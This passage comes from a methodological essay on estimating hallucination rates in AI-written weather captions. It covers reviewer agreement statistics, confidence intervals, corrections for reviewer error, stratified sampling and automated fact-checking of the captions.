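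Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches heavy snow at 12 °C may still miss plausible rain on a dry day. Organisers could take accurate weather captions from all three systems and change one claim in each, for example by moving the pressure minimum by three hours, turning a rise into a fall, or adding rain to a day that had a front but no rain. Taking the same number of captions from each system would keep the planted errors from revealing which system wrote which caption. The organisers would have to exclude these captions from the hallucination rates, but could use the share of planted errors that reviewers caught to correct those rates for missed errors.

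Reviewers also need to be tested on some captions that look wrong but are true. Otherwise, a person who flagged everything would catch every planted error and pass. Thomson and Reiter's passing mark has this weakness, since it depends only on the share of known errors that a candidate finds. A true caption about a night-time temperature jump of 10 °C within minutes would work well, because a reviewer who does not check the record will probably reject it.

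## How far reviewers agree, and what agreement shows

MACC's 3.8% hallucination rate would mean little if it depended on which eight meteorologists read the captions. Organisers can test for this by having several reviewers judge the same texts and measuring how often their verdicts match. Zhang does not report such a figure. Other studies do, but the usual agreement statistics can be misleading when errors are rare, and reviewers who agree can still be wrong.

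### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of texts on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it makes reviewers look more reliable than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two people who each flagged 4% of the captions at random would agree on about 92% of the captions, because both would pass nearly all of them.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

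κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each reviewer had flagged as many captions as they actually did, but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

### Why rare errors lower kappa

Suppose two reviewers check 400 captions from each of two systems.

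| | System with few errors | System with many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Captions each reviewer flagged | 16 | 96 |
| Both flagged | 8 | 88 |
| Only one flagged | 16 | 16 |
| Neither flagged | 376 | 296 |
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.3% | 63.5% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.89 |

For the first system, the probability that both reviewers flag a caption by chance is 0.04 × 0.04, and the probability that both pass it is 0.96 × 0.96. These add up to 0.923, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.48.

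The reviewers disagree about 16 captions for each system. That is few compared with the 88 captions they both flagged for the second system, but for the first, each reviewer passed half of the captions the other flagged. Kappa is lower for the first system because the reviewers' flags are much less dependable there, even though their verdicts match just as often.

In the example, the better system's rate is 2% if a caption counts only when both reviewers flag it, and 6% if one flag is enough. The other system's rate moves only from 22% to 26%. The better system has the lower rate either way, but the other system's rate is eleven times as high under the first rule and just over four times as high under the second. The numbers of flags in the example are close to those for MACC (15) and GPT-4o (98), if Zhang's rates count captions, so the same amount of disagreement would make MACC's rate much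 less certain than GPT-4o's.

Combining the systems hides this problem. Kappa for all 800 captions would be 0.83, which looks reassuring but gives almost no indication of how well reviewers agree on the better system's captions. Organisers should therefore calculate agreement separately for each system.

Kappa is also unstable when there are few flags. If the reviewers had shared nine flags instead of eight on the first system, kappa would have risen from 0.48 to 0.54, while one more shared flag on the second system would have raised it only from 0.89 to 0.90. If a system made no errors and neither reviewer flagged anything, kappa would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

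Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no verdicts, its Pe is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of captions that the reviewers flag. Pe is therefore small when nearly all the captions are clean. AC1 is 0.96 for the first system and 0.94 for the second. Its supporters can fairly say that a kappa of 0.48 is a strange way to describe two reviewers who gave the same verdict on 384 of 400 captions, and that AC1 doesn't jump when one verdict changes.

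AC1's drawback is that it can be high even when the reviewers have not agreed on a single error. If they each flag 16 captions and share none, they still agree on 92% of the captions, and AC1 is 0.91, while kappa is −0.04. AC1 is a reasonable guide to how often reviewers' verdicts match, but a poor guide to whether a second reviewer would confirm a flag. The most direct figure for that is the share of all flags that the other reviewer matched, which is 50% for the first system in the table and 92% for the second. Publishing the four counts would let readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

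### Measures for other kinds of verdict

Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The organisers choose the weights that set how much smaller. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference counts as a quarter of the largest possible disagreement with linear weights but a sixteenth with squared weights, so the same scores can give different kappas.

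Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more reviewers who sort texts into unordered categories. Every text needs the same number of verdicts, but different reviewers can judge different texts.

Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of reviewers, with missing verdicts, and with categories, ranks or scores. Liu calculated it separately for eight captioning systems, and it ranged from 0.75 to 0.82. Agreement was highest for captions from a single model and slightly lower for some of the more complex systems. Liu says this is because the quality of those systems' captions varied more with the weather. But more variation in quality should by itself raise alpha, because small differences between reviewers matter less when the texts differ more in quality. Perhaps the more elaborate captions were harder to judge.

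The intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between texts rather than differences between reviewers. One version is lower when a reviewer is always a point stricter than the others, while another is unaffected because the ranking of the texts doesn't change. A third describes the average of several reviewers' scores and is usually higher than the figure for one reviewer. A study needs to state which version it used.

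None of these measures suits reviewers who may mark any words they like. Kasner and colleagues explain that Cohen's kappa needs a fixed list of units, but here each reviewer decides how many marks to make and where. One solution is to measure how many characters the marks share. If one reviewer marks "heavy rain" and another marks "bringing heavy rain", they share 10 characters, which is all of the first mark and 10 of the 19 characters in the second. The F1 score, which combines these two proportions, is 0.69, although both reviewers found the same error.

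Another measure, gamma, finds the best pairing of the two reviewers' marks, then penalises differences in position and category. It can give partial credit for marks that nearly match, and it corrects for chance agreement. Its maximum is 1, and it has no lower limit. It is undefined when either reviewer marks nothing, which will often happen with accurate captions. Kasner and colleagues therefore use a separate score for those texts, equal to 1 if neither reviewer marked anything, 1/2 if one made a single mark, 1/3 if one made two, and so on. When seven of the researchers marked the same 12 descriptions of data, their average gamma was 0.40 and their average F1 score was 0.44, even though they had helped to develop the guidelines.

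### Three meteorologists and 100 claims

Yu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how far weather experts agree, because all three of their meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims, drawn from five randomly chosen forecasting tasks. The meteorologists checked claims from a model's report against a human forecaster's report, and claims from the forecaster's report against the model's. They labelled each claim supported, refuted or neutral without knowing which report the model had written.

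| Pair of experts | Same label | Kappa | No outright reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 48% | 0.22 | 90% |
| First and third | 46% | 0.21 | 86% |
| Second and third | 57% | 0.31 | 89% |

An outright reversal means that one expert called the claim supported and the other called it refuted.

Two professional meteorologists therefore chose the same label for only about half the claims, compared with roughly a third expected by chance. The pairwise figures also imply that all three experts agreed on between 26 and 43 of the 100 claims. Yu and colleagues conclude that the task is difficult even for specialists.

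The last column looks better, and it shows that most disagreements were about whether the other report settled the matter. The first two experts disagreed on 52 claims but reversed each other on only 10. But this measure is lenient. An expert who labelled every claim neutral would never reverse anyone, and two people choosing among the three labels at random would avoid a reversal 78% of the time.

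One report that Yu and colleagues reproduce shows how such disagreements can arise. It forecasts occasional precipitation in the Pacific Northwest and the northern Rockies. The forecaster mentions possible light snow in the northern Rockies but expects the rest of the West to stay generally dry. A reader could call the claim supported because of the snow, refuted because of the dry weather, or neutral because the evidence is mixed. Splitting the claim by region would remove most of the difficulty.

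Zhang's experts probably had an easier task, because they were looking for contradictions between a caption and a weather record, and there is little to dispute when a rain gauge shows zero all day. The low kappas in this audit are a reason for caution when judging one text against another, but they don't show that meteorologists would disagree as much about MACC's captions.

### Why the published figures can't be ranked

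Agreement was much higher in two other studies. The two experts who reviewed tropical cyclone data for Xiao and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.72. In the basketball study by Thomson and Reiter, Fleiss' kappa for the type of error was 0.79. The three studies measured different things, so these figures don't show whether basketball fans are more reliable reviewers than meteorologists.

Xiao and colleagues had experts give scores from 1 to 5 and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close scores. Yu and colleagues used unweighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between supported and neutral as heavily as one between supported and refuted. Xiao and colleagues don't state which weights they used. They report kappa for each category of item, from 0.69 to 0.75, but not for each scale, so the experts may have agreed more about informativeness than about plausibility.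 They also don't report how often the experts agreed on whether a label was right, which would be closer to agreement about hallucinations. Still, a kappa of 0.72 is good when most scores are high, because kappa tends to be low when reviewers use only part of a scale.

The basketball figure of 0.79 measures only how well annotators agreed on the type of error they had found, and Thomson and Reiter calculated it after removing some disagreements. They first corrected annotations that broke their rules, such as a wrong day of the week marked as a wrong word instead of a wrong name. They then considered only errors that at least two of the three annotators had marked.

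The reported kappa of 0.79 also seems to leave out missed errors. Recalculating Fleiss' kappa from the study's table gives 0.79 only if every error that one annotator left unmarked is excluded. If "no error" counts as a verdict, kappa falls to about 0.58, and even this excludes errors that only one person marked. The 0.79 is a fair answer to the question Thomson and Reiter asked, but it should not be quoted as agreement about whether a text contains errors.

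It isn't safe to compare studies by the adjectives attached to their figures either. Liu calls an alpha of 0.78 "substantial", a customary word for values between about 0.6 and 0.8. The word doesn't reflect how rare the errors were, how many categories the reviewers had, or whether anyone corrected their verdicts before alpha was calculated.

### When nobody reads the same text

Agreement can be calculated only if at least two people review some of the same texts. The *EarthAlign* audit had one annotator. Donaldson and colleagues had 17 experts, but only a handful of the models' answers about life cycle assessment received more than one review, and some received none. The survey website assigned answers to reviewers at random, and reviewers could stop whenever they liked.

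Donaldson and colleagues used the standard error of each model's scores as a proxy for agreement between reviewers. It is a poor proxy because it also reflects differences between answers. If a model gave some excellent answers and some terrible ones, its standard error would be large even if every expert agreed on which were which. The standard error also shrinks as reviews accumulate, whether or not the reviewers agree. GPT-4.1 had one of the smallest standard errors, which the researchers attribute partly to its having more reviews.

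The organisers could have roughly estimated agreement by having a second expert read 40 randomly chosen answers. Rare errors would need a larger sample, since reviewers would flag only one or two of 40 captions from a system like MACC.

### Agreement and correctness

Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose 30 of 400 captions contain a contradiction, and two reviewers both find the 16 obvious ones and miss the other 14. Their kappa is 1, but they report a hallucination rate of 4% when the true rate is 7.5%. Colleagues are especially likely to miss the same errors, because they may have learned the same habits.

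Disagreement doesn't reveal the true rate either. In the earlier example, two reviewers each flagged 16 captions and shared 8. If every flag that only one of them made was a mistake, there are 8 faulty captions. If instead every flag was correct, each reviewer overlooked some errors. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 16, which suggests that each finds about half of the errors. That would mean about 32 faulty captions, 8 of which neither reviewer noticed. The same verdicts are therefore compatible with a true rate of 2% or 8%. The higher figure assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the true rate could be higher.

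Planted errors help to decide between these explanations. Without them, someone has to check the disputed flags. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 marks by online workers who had passed a test of agreement with the researchers, and judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct, 17 in the wrong category, 31 incorrect and 7 impossible to decide. Passing the test evidently did not guarantee good work afterwards. The researchers' verdicts may also contain errors, and the workers had a hard task, with six categories to choose from.

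Two reviewers can disagree without either making a mistake, because the text is ambiguous. Thomson and Reiter discuss the sentence "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points". One reviewer could replace the team with the 76ers, and another could replace the player with Josh Richardson. They agree that the sentence is false but mark different words.

Agreement also depends on the kind of error. All three basketball annotators gave the same verdict on 67% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the other wrong words, such as "strong" for a poor first half. Weather reviewers would probably show a similar pattern, agreeing almost unanimously about a wrong temperature but much less about "steadily". An even split over "steadily" would be useful information about the word, and replacing the reviewers would not change that split.

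### What to do with conflicting verdicts

A majority vote is the simplest way to settle disagreements. It discards one reviewer's careless flags, but also real errors that only one reviewer noticed. Suppose 16 of 400 captions are false, and three reviewers work independently, each catching 70% of the false captions and wrongly flagging 2% of the sound ones.

| Rule | False captions flagged | Sound captions flagged | Reported rate |
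|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 11 | 8 | 4.7% |
| At least one of three | 16 | 23 | 9.5% |
| At least two of three | 13 | Fewer than 1 | 3.2% |
| All three | 5 | 0 | 1.4% |

The true rate of false captions is 4%. The majority vote gives a rate fairly close to that, and nearly all its flags are correct. The single reviewer's rate is about as close, but only because missed errors and false alarms partly cancel out. Counting a caption as false if any reviewer flags it catches almost every false caption, but more than half of the flagged captions are sound. When a system makes few errors, wrongly flagging even a small share of its many sound captions can produce more false alarms than there are real errors.

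Voting works less well with more than two labels. In Yu and colleagues' study, the experts chose three different labels for between 1 and 35 claims; the published figures don't allow a more exact count. The study labelled each of these claims neutral, so its final labels don't distinguish them from claims that all the experts considered neutral.

Discussion corrects oversights better than voting does, but it is less useful for deciding whether a word like "steadily" is accurate, because the more senior or more stubborn reviewer may prevail. Reviewers nearly always agree after a discussion, so agreement measured then is not evidence that their separate judgments were reliable.

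The organisers can also report the disagreement by publishing how many captions received no flags, one flag, two flags and so on. This adds only one row to a table, and it can change how a rate looks. Suppose all eight of Zhang's experts read every MACC caption and the 3.8% is the average of their flag rates, which would mean about 120 flags in total. All eight experts could have flagged the same 15 captions, in which case MACC made a few errors that nobody disputes. Or each flag could have fallen on a different caption, in which case 30% of MACC's captions drew an objection, each from only one expert.

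## How many descriptions must be reviewed

Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, their results would depend on which weather records were sampled. They saw only 400 from MeteoCap-3B, which has about 105 million captions, and another random 400 would have given a few more or fewer faulty captions. The published percentages suggest that each system described all 400 records and each caption received one yes-or-no verdict. If so, the experts flagged 15 of MACC's captions, 73 of Claude-4.5's and 98 of GPT-4o's. Those counts are large enough to show that MACC contradicted its data less often than the other two systems did, but they leave its own rate uncertain by a factor of more than two.

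### The interval around a rate

Whether a rate needs an interval depends on the question. If the question is only how many of these 400 captions contain a contradiction, 15 is the complete answer, provided that the verdicts are right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the American standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on the population. The statement that MACC "invents facts in about 4% of its descriptions" is about the population, so it needs an interval.

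A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook formula for a rate *p* among *n* captions is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This formula fails when errors are very rare. If reviewers flag none of 400 captions, *p* is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the system never errs. If they flag one, two or three, the interval extends below zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 test questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

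They recommend either a Bayesian interval or one that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. Wilson's interval contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed one. Its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

The centre of the interval is the rate the reviewers would have found if they had read about four more captions and flagged two of them. For MACC, the centre is 4.2%, compared with an observed rate of 3.75%.

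| System | Captions flagged | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACC | 15 of 400 | 1.9–5.6% | 2.3–6.1% |
| Claude-4.5 | 73 of 400 | 14.5–22.0% | 14.8–22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98 of 400 | 20.3–28.7% | 20.5–28.9% |

With 400 captions the two methods nearly agree. Either way, "about 4%" could mean one caption in 43 or one in 16.

Zhang's wording could also mean that the 400 instances were split among the three systems. MACC's rate would then be about 5 captions out of 133, and the interval would run from 1.6 to 8.5%. The published figures fit this design badly, because GPT-4o's 24.5% falls between the rates for 32 flags out of 133 (24.1%) and 33 flags (24.8%).

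Halving the width of an interval requires reviewing four times as many captions. Organisers would need about 1,400 captions to estimate a rate near 3.8% to within one percentage point either way, and about 5,600 to estimate it to within half a point.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators publish standard errors or intervals with their results. It was written on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, and covers automated tests, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. *evalci* (2026) presents a free program that computes intervals and significance tests from a table of verdicts. The paper's rationale is that existing statistical methods lacked a convenient tool.

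### Comparing systems on the same records

MACC's lead is far too large to be due to chance. Its interval ends at 6.1%, and Claude-4.5's begins at 14.8%. The two intervals would not overlap even if only 133 captions from each system were reviewed.

The gap between GPT-4o and Claude-4.5 is less certain. Their intervals overlap between 20.5 and 22.3%, but overlapping intervals do not show that two systems are equally good. To compare the systems, organisers need an interval for the difference. If the two systems had described different records, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 2.9 percentage points. The 6.25-point gap would then have an interval of 0.6 to 11.9 points, which only just excludes zero.

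But this calculation ignores the fact that the systems described the same records. Some records are hard for any system, perhaps because a sensor failed or the wind kept changing. If a sample contains many such records, both rates rise and the gap between them hardly changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises researchers to analyse the difference on each question, which gives more precision without additional data.

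For yes-or-no verdicts, the usual method is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It leaves out the records on which both systems erred or neither did, because these don't favour either system. Let *b* be the number of records on which only GPT-4o erred, and *c* the number on which only Claude-4.5 erred. If the systems were equally reliable, each of these records would be like the toss of a fair coin, and *b* and *c* would be about equal. The test statistic is

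(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. Here *b* − *c* must be 25, since the totals are 98 and 73, but *b* + *c* depends on how many records defeated both systems. Zhang does not report that number.

| Records on which both erred | Only GPT-4o erred | Only Claude-4.5 erred | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 73 | 3.7 | 0.056 |
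| 18 (expected if unrelated) | 80 | 55 | 4.6 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 48 | 23 | 8.8 | 0.003 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the systems were equally reliable. The same two published rates can therefore be weak or strong evidence that Claude-4.5 is better than GPT-4o. The bottom row is more plausible than the top one because systems reading the same difficult record often fail together.

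Three systems also allow three comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. A simple and strict correction is to divide the 5% threshold by three and require a p-value below 0.017. The difference in the middle row would then not be significant, but MACC's lead over Claude-4.5 would be, by a wide margin. In the least favourable case, where the two systems never erred on the same record, the statistic would still be 38.

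Organisers can do this calculation before the review to decide how many records they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.25 points between two systems, they need about 670 records if the systems' errors are unrelated, but about 350 if the errors overlap as in the bottom row. In an example that uses graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. Four hundred captions were more than enough to detect a gap as wide as MACC's, but they would be too few to separate MACC from a successor that made errors in 2% of its captions.

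### Captions that share a reviewer

All these intervals treat the 400 verdicts as independent, but verdicts from the same reviewer probably aren't. If eight experts each read 50 of MACC's captions, a strict expert will flag several doubtful captions that a lenient one would accept. The 400 verdicts therefore reflect only eight standards of strictness.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimate:

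1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *m* is the number of captions per reviewer, and *ρ* is the correlation between two verdicts by the same reviewer. If each reviewer judges 50 captions and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The 400 captions then carry as much information as about 116 independent ones, and MACC's interval widens to roughly 1.5 to 9%.

When errors are rare, even a correlation of 0.05 implies that the experts differ a great deal. If the average expert flags 3.8% of MACC's captions, the standard deviation of the experts' underlying flag rates would have to be about 4 points, so some would flag almost nothing and others 10%. If the standard deviation were about 2 points, the correlation would be 0.01 and the captions would be equivalent to about 268 independent ones. The lower correlation seems more likely because Zhang's experts were looking for plain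 contradictions, which leaves less room for differences in strictness.

If all eight experts read every caption, they would produce 3,200 verdicts, but on only 400 records. Treating those verdicts as 3,200 separate captions would therefore give an interval that is much too narrow, 3.2 to 4.5%. The extra readings would reduce the effect of any one expert's habits, but not the effect of which records happened to be drawn.

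Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when an analysis ignores the fact that the same people labelled many items. They simulated comparisons between two models by resampling real labels from people who had judged whether conversations were safe or comments toxic. In one comparison with 5,000 labels, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored this repetition and 0.045 when it accounted for it. In another dataset, each batch of 20 comments had its own group of raters, much as each weather expert might have a separate pile of captions. Modelling the batches raised the number of labels needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures tested. People disagree more about toxicity than about rainfall totals, so the increase for weather captions would probably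 be smaller.

Records can also form clusters. If a sample included records from ten stations hit by the same storm, a system that misread one might misread them all. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test, which has several questions about each passage, were three times as large once he allowed for clustering. A random draw of 400 from a hundred million records would seldom include the same storm twice, but clustering would be a problem if organisers drew every record from one region or one winter.

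Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the standard correction for clusters is unreliable when there are few clusters, which is a problem with only eight reviewers. Shuffling the captions before assigning them keeps any one expert from getting all the captions about storms. Each expert should also judge all three systems' captions for the same records, because a strict expert then raises all three rates and affects the comparison much less.

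### When reviewers find no errors

As systems improve, reviewers will often flag no errors. When *n* captions contain no errors, the rule of three puts the true error rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 400 captions, that limit is 0.75%, or about one caption in 133.

The rule follows from the probability that *n* captions are all clean, which is (1 − *r*)^*n* if the true rate is *r*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 2.996/*n*, which rounds to 3/*n*. A higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. People who accept a 10% risk can use 2.303/*n* instead. The service described in *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many documents match a description, uses this bound when none of the documents it samples match, because an interval of "zero to zero" would imply a certainty that no sample can give.

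To show that fewer than one caption in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers would have to read 3,000 captions without finding an error. At a caption a minute, that would take 50 hours. If they found one error, they would need to read about 4,750 captions in total, and if they found two, about 6,300. The system must also be considerably better than the target to pass reliably. With a true error rate of one in 2,000, it would produce 3,000 captions without an error only 22% of the time. Thomson and Reiter guess that medical reports should average fewer than 0.001 errors, but it is very hard to test whether a system meets that standard using human reviewers.

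*Bellman Language Models* (2026), which uses the rule to decide when a program has seen enough conversations, notes two conditions. The number of cases must be fixed in advance, because someone who keeps checking and stops at a convenient moment is more likely to get a good result by chance. The mix of cases must also stay the same, because three thousand clean captions from calm summer days are little evidence of how accurate captions will be for hurricanes.

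### Correcting for missed errors and false flags

A larger sample does not make careless reviewers more accurate. If they overlook one error in five, they will overlook about the same share in 40,000 captions as in 400, and the larger sample will only narrow the confidence interval around an estimated error rate that is too low.

Two figures describe how accurate reviewers are. Sensitivity is the share of faulty captions that they flag, and specificity is the share of sound captions that they pass. The observed rate combines correct flags on faulty captions with mistaken flags on sound ones:

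observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, but it works equally well for people. Nobody has measured the sensitivity or specificity of Zhang's experts. Suppose they flag 80% of faulty captions and pass 98% of sound ones.

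| System | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| MACC | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude-4.5 | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 28.8% |

The correction lowers MACC's rate and raises the others. At a true rate of 2.3%, about 9 of MACC's 400 captions are faulty. The experts miss 2 of these but wrongly flag 8 of the 391 sound ones. With GPT-4o, they miss about 23 faulty captions and wrongly flag only 6. At these levels of accuracy, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 9.1% and too low when it is above. Reviewers' mistakes would therefore make MACC's lead look smaller than it is. GPT-4o's observed rate is about 6 times MACC's, but its corrected rate is more than 12 times MACC's.

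MACC's corrected rate depends almost entirely on specificity. If the experts never flagged a sound caption (a specificity of 1), the rate would be 4.8%. It falls to 3.5% at a specificity of 0.99, to 1.0% at 0.97, and below zero, which is impossible, at 0.96. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes, warns that when the true rate is near one in 1,000, false flags outnumber real cases and the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. The study applies the formula only to reports picked out by an earlier search, about 78% of which were real cases.

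Weather reviewers could do something similar by having other experts re-examine every flagged caption. For MACC, checking the 15 flagged captions would take less than an hour and remove most of the false flags, but it would not find the errors that everyone had missed.

Organisers could estimate reviewers' sensitivity by planting errors in captions and measuring the share that reviewers catch. To estimate specificity, they also need captions that they know to be accurate, perhaps because several experts have checked every claim.

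These checks need to be large because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Suppose the experts catch 80 of 100 planted errors and pass 98 of 100 sound captions. The formula of Lee and colleagues, which includes the uncertainty in both figures, then gives a 95% interval for MACC's corrected rate of zero to about 6.4%. With 1,000 sound captions instead of 100, the upper limit falls to about 5.5%. Adding planted errors would hardly change the interval, because when faulty captions are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from how often experts wrongly flag sound ones. At these values, the best mix is about 15 sound captions per planted error for MACC and about one per planted error for GPT-4o.

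*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a check of realistic size, in which a model judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If reviewers had these same error rates, MACC's corrected rate would be 0.7%. If they had wrongly flagged one more of the 94 items, the corrected rate would be negative.

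Reviewers' accuracy measured on one system may not hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one correction for several models assumes the judge is equally accurate on all of them. MACC's checker removes the most obvious errors, so those that remain may be harder to spot. If experts caught 80% of GPT-4o's errors but only half of MACC's, MACC's corrected error rate would be 3.8%. The errors planted in MACC's captions should therefore be subtle.

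### An average that can hide the storms

A random sample of 400 follows the mix of weather in MeteoCap-3B, with about 240 steady records, 120 transitional and 40 volatile. Zhang does not report error rates for each class. This is one set of results that would give MACC's overall rate:

| Class | Captions | Flagged | Rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 240 | 3 | 1.3% | 0.4–3.6% |
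| Transitional | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 1.3–8.3% |
| Volatile | 40 | 8 | 20.0% | 10.5–34.8% |
| All | 400 | 15 | 3.8% | 2.3–6.1% |

In this example, one in five captions about volatile weather is wrong, although the overall error rate is below 4%. The published rate is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 15 errors among the 40 captions about volatile weather (0 to 37.5%), so a reader who cares about storms learns very little from it.

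Stratified sampling deals with this by drawing a separate random sample from each class. Organisers could take about 133 records from each instead of 240, 120 and 40. If the volatile rate were still about 20%, its interval would narrow to roughly 14 to 28%. The sample would now contain far too much bad weather, so the organisers have to weight each class by its share of the collection to get the overall rate:

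0.6 × 1.25% + 0.3 × 3.33% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.75%.

Without the weights, the rate would appear to be about 8%.

Reviewing equal numbers of captions from each class can make the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. If all three classes had the same error rate, the standard error of the overall rate would rise from 0.95 to 1.1 points, because fewer captions would come from the steady class, which has the most weight. In the example above, the standard error would fall to about 0.8 points, because errors are concentrated in the volatile class and extra captions are most useful there. The possible loss of precision seems worth accepting to find out about storms.

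Reviewers may also be less accurate when the weather is complicated. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers the same problem in counting posts that break a website's rules. If labelling mistakes are more common on difficult items, a correction based on easy ones will be wrong. Measuring sensitivity and specificity on items drawn the same way as the main sample avoids this. For weather captions, this means planting errors in volatile records as well as calm ones, and correcting each class separately.

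A random sample from MeteoCap-3B supports conclusions only about captions for the stations and years in that collection. It does not show how MACC would perform on data from a new kind of sensor or from a mountain station where half the readings are missing.

If 3.8% of the collection's 105 million captions contradict their data, about 4 million are faulty. The interval from 2.3 to 6.1% corresponds to between 2.4 and 6.4 million. In the example with three classes, more than 2 million of the faulty captions would describe volatile weather.

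## How automated fact-checking compares with expert review

To measure an error rate near 3.8% to within half a percentage point, experts would have to read about 5,600 captions. Kasner and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took nine seconds per text. At that speed, a language model could check all the captions in 14 hours, for about $59 at early-2025 prices. The online workers in the same study took more than two minutes per text and would have cost about $2,800 for the same number of texts. Meteorologists would cost more. The saving is worthwhile only if the automatic verdicts are right, or if organisers can measure how wrong they are and correct for it.

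### Three checks on one caption

An extraction metric is a program that pulls facts out of a text in a fixed form, such as "lowest pressure: 1002 hPa", and checks them against the source data. In the running example, it would find the two temperatures, the pressure and the time, which all match the record. It would miss the heavy rain because that phrase contains no number to look up, so the caption would get a perfect score.

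A program can also compute what a claim implies. To check "heavy rain", it finds the largest hourly total in the record and compares it with a threshold. The gauge recorded zero all day, so the claim fails whatever threshold the programmer chose. "Steadily" is harder, because the programmer first has to choose one of its meanings. A rule that requires an even drop would reject the word, because two hours account for most of the drop instead of about a twelfth of it. Somebody has to write a rule for every such word, and claims without a rule go unchecked.

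A judge model receives the record and the caption, splits the caption into claims and labels each one. It doesn't need a separate rule for terms such as "steadily" or "cold front", so it can assess the whole caption. But it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the caption, such as misreading a column or accepting an unsupported claim of heavy rain because rain often accompanies a cold front.

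| Claim | Extraction metric | Computation by program | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures, pressure and time | Confirms | Confirms | Should confirm |
| "Steadily" | Misses | Depends on the rule | Could go either way |
| Cold front | Misses | Needs a rule about fronts | Could go either way |
| Heavy rain | Misses | Refutes | Should refute |

### Looking up extracted facts

The best-known extraction metric for descriptions of data is Relation Generation, which Sam Wiseman and colleagues proposed in 2017 for basketball reports. Developers reported scores above 90% on it. However, the metric found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names in the 21 stories that annotators marked under the 2020 protocol, and it could not report any other kind of error. Overall, it found about a quarter of the errors in those stories.

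Automated checking was difficult partly because a text can state a fact in a different form from the data. The basketball data gave only the points for each quarter, so the metric had nothing to compare with a false half-time score. A weather caption that gave the morning's total rainfall would cause the same problem if the record contained only hourly figures.

In 2021 four teams tried to improve on earlier methods. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, gave them 60 basketball reports with the errors marked for developing their methods, then tested the methods on 30 new reports containing 622 errors.

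| Entry | Share of errors found | Share of its marks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, program and one annotator | 84% | 88% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% |
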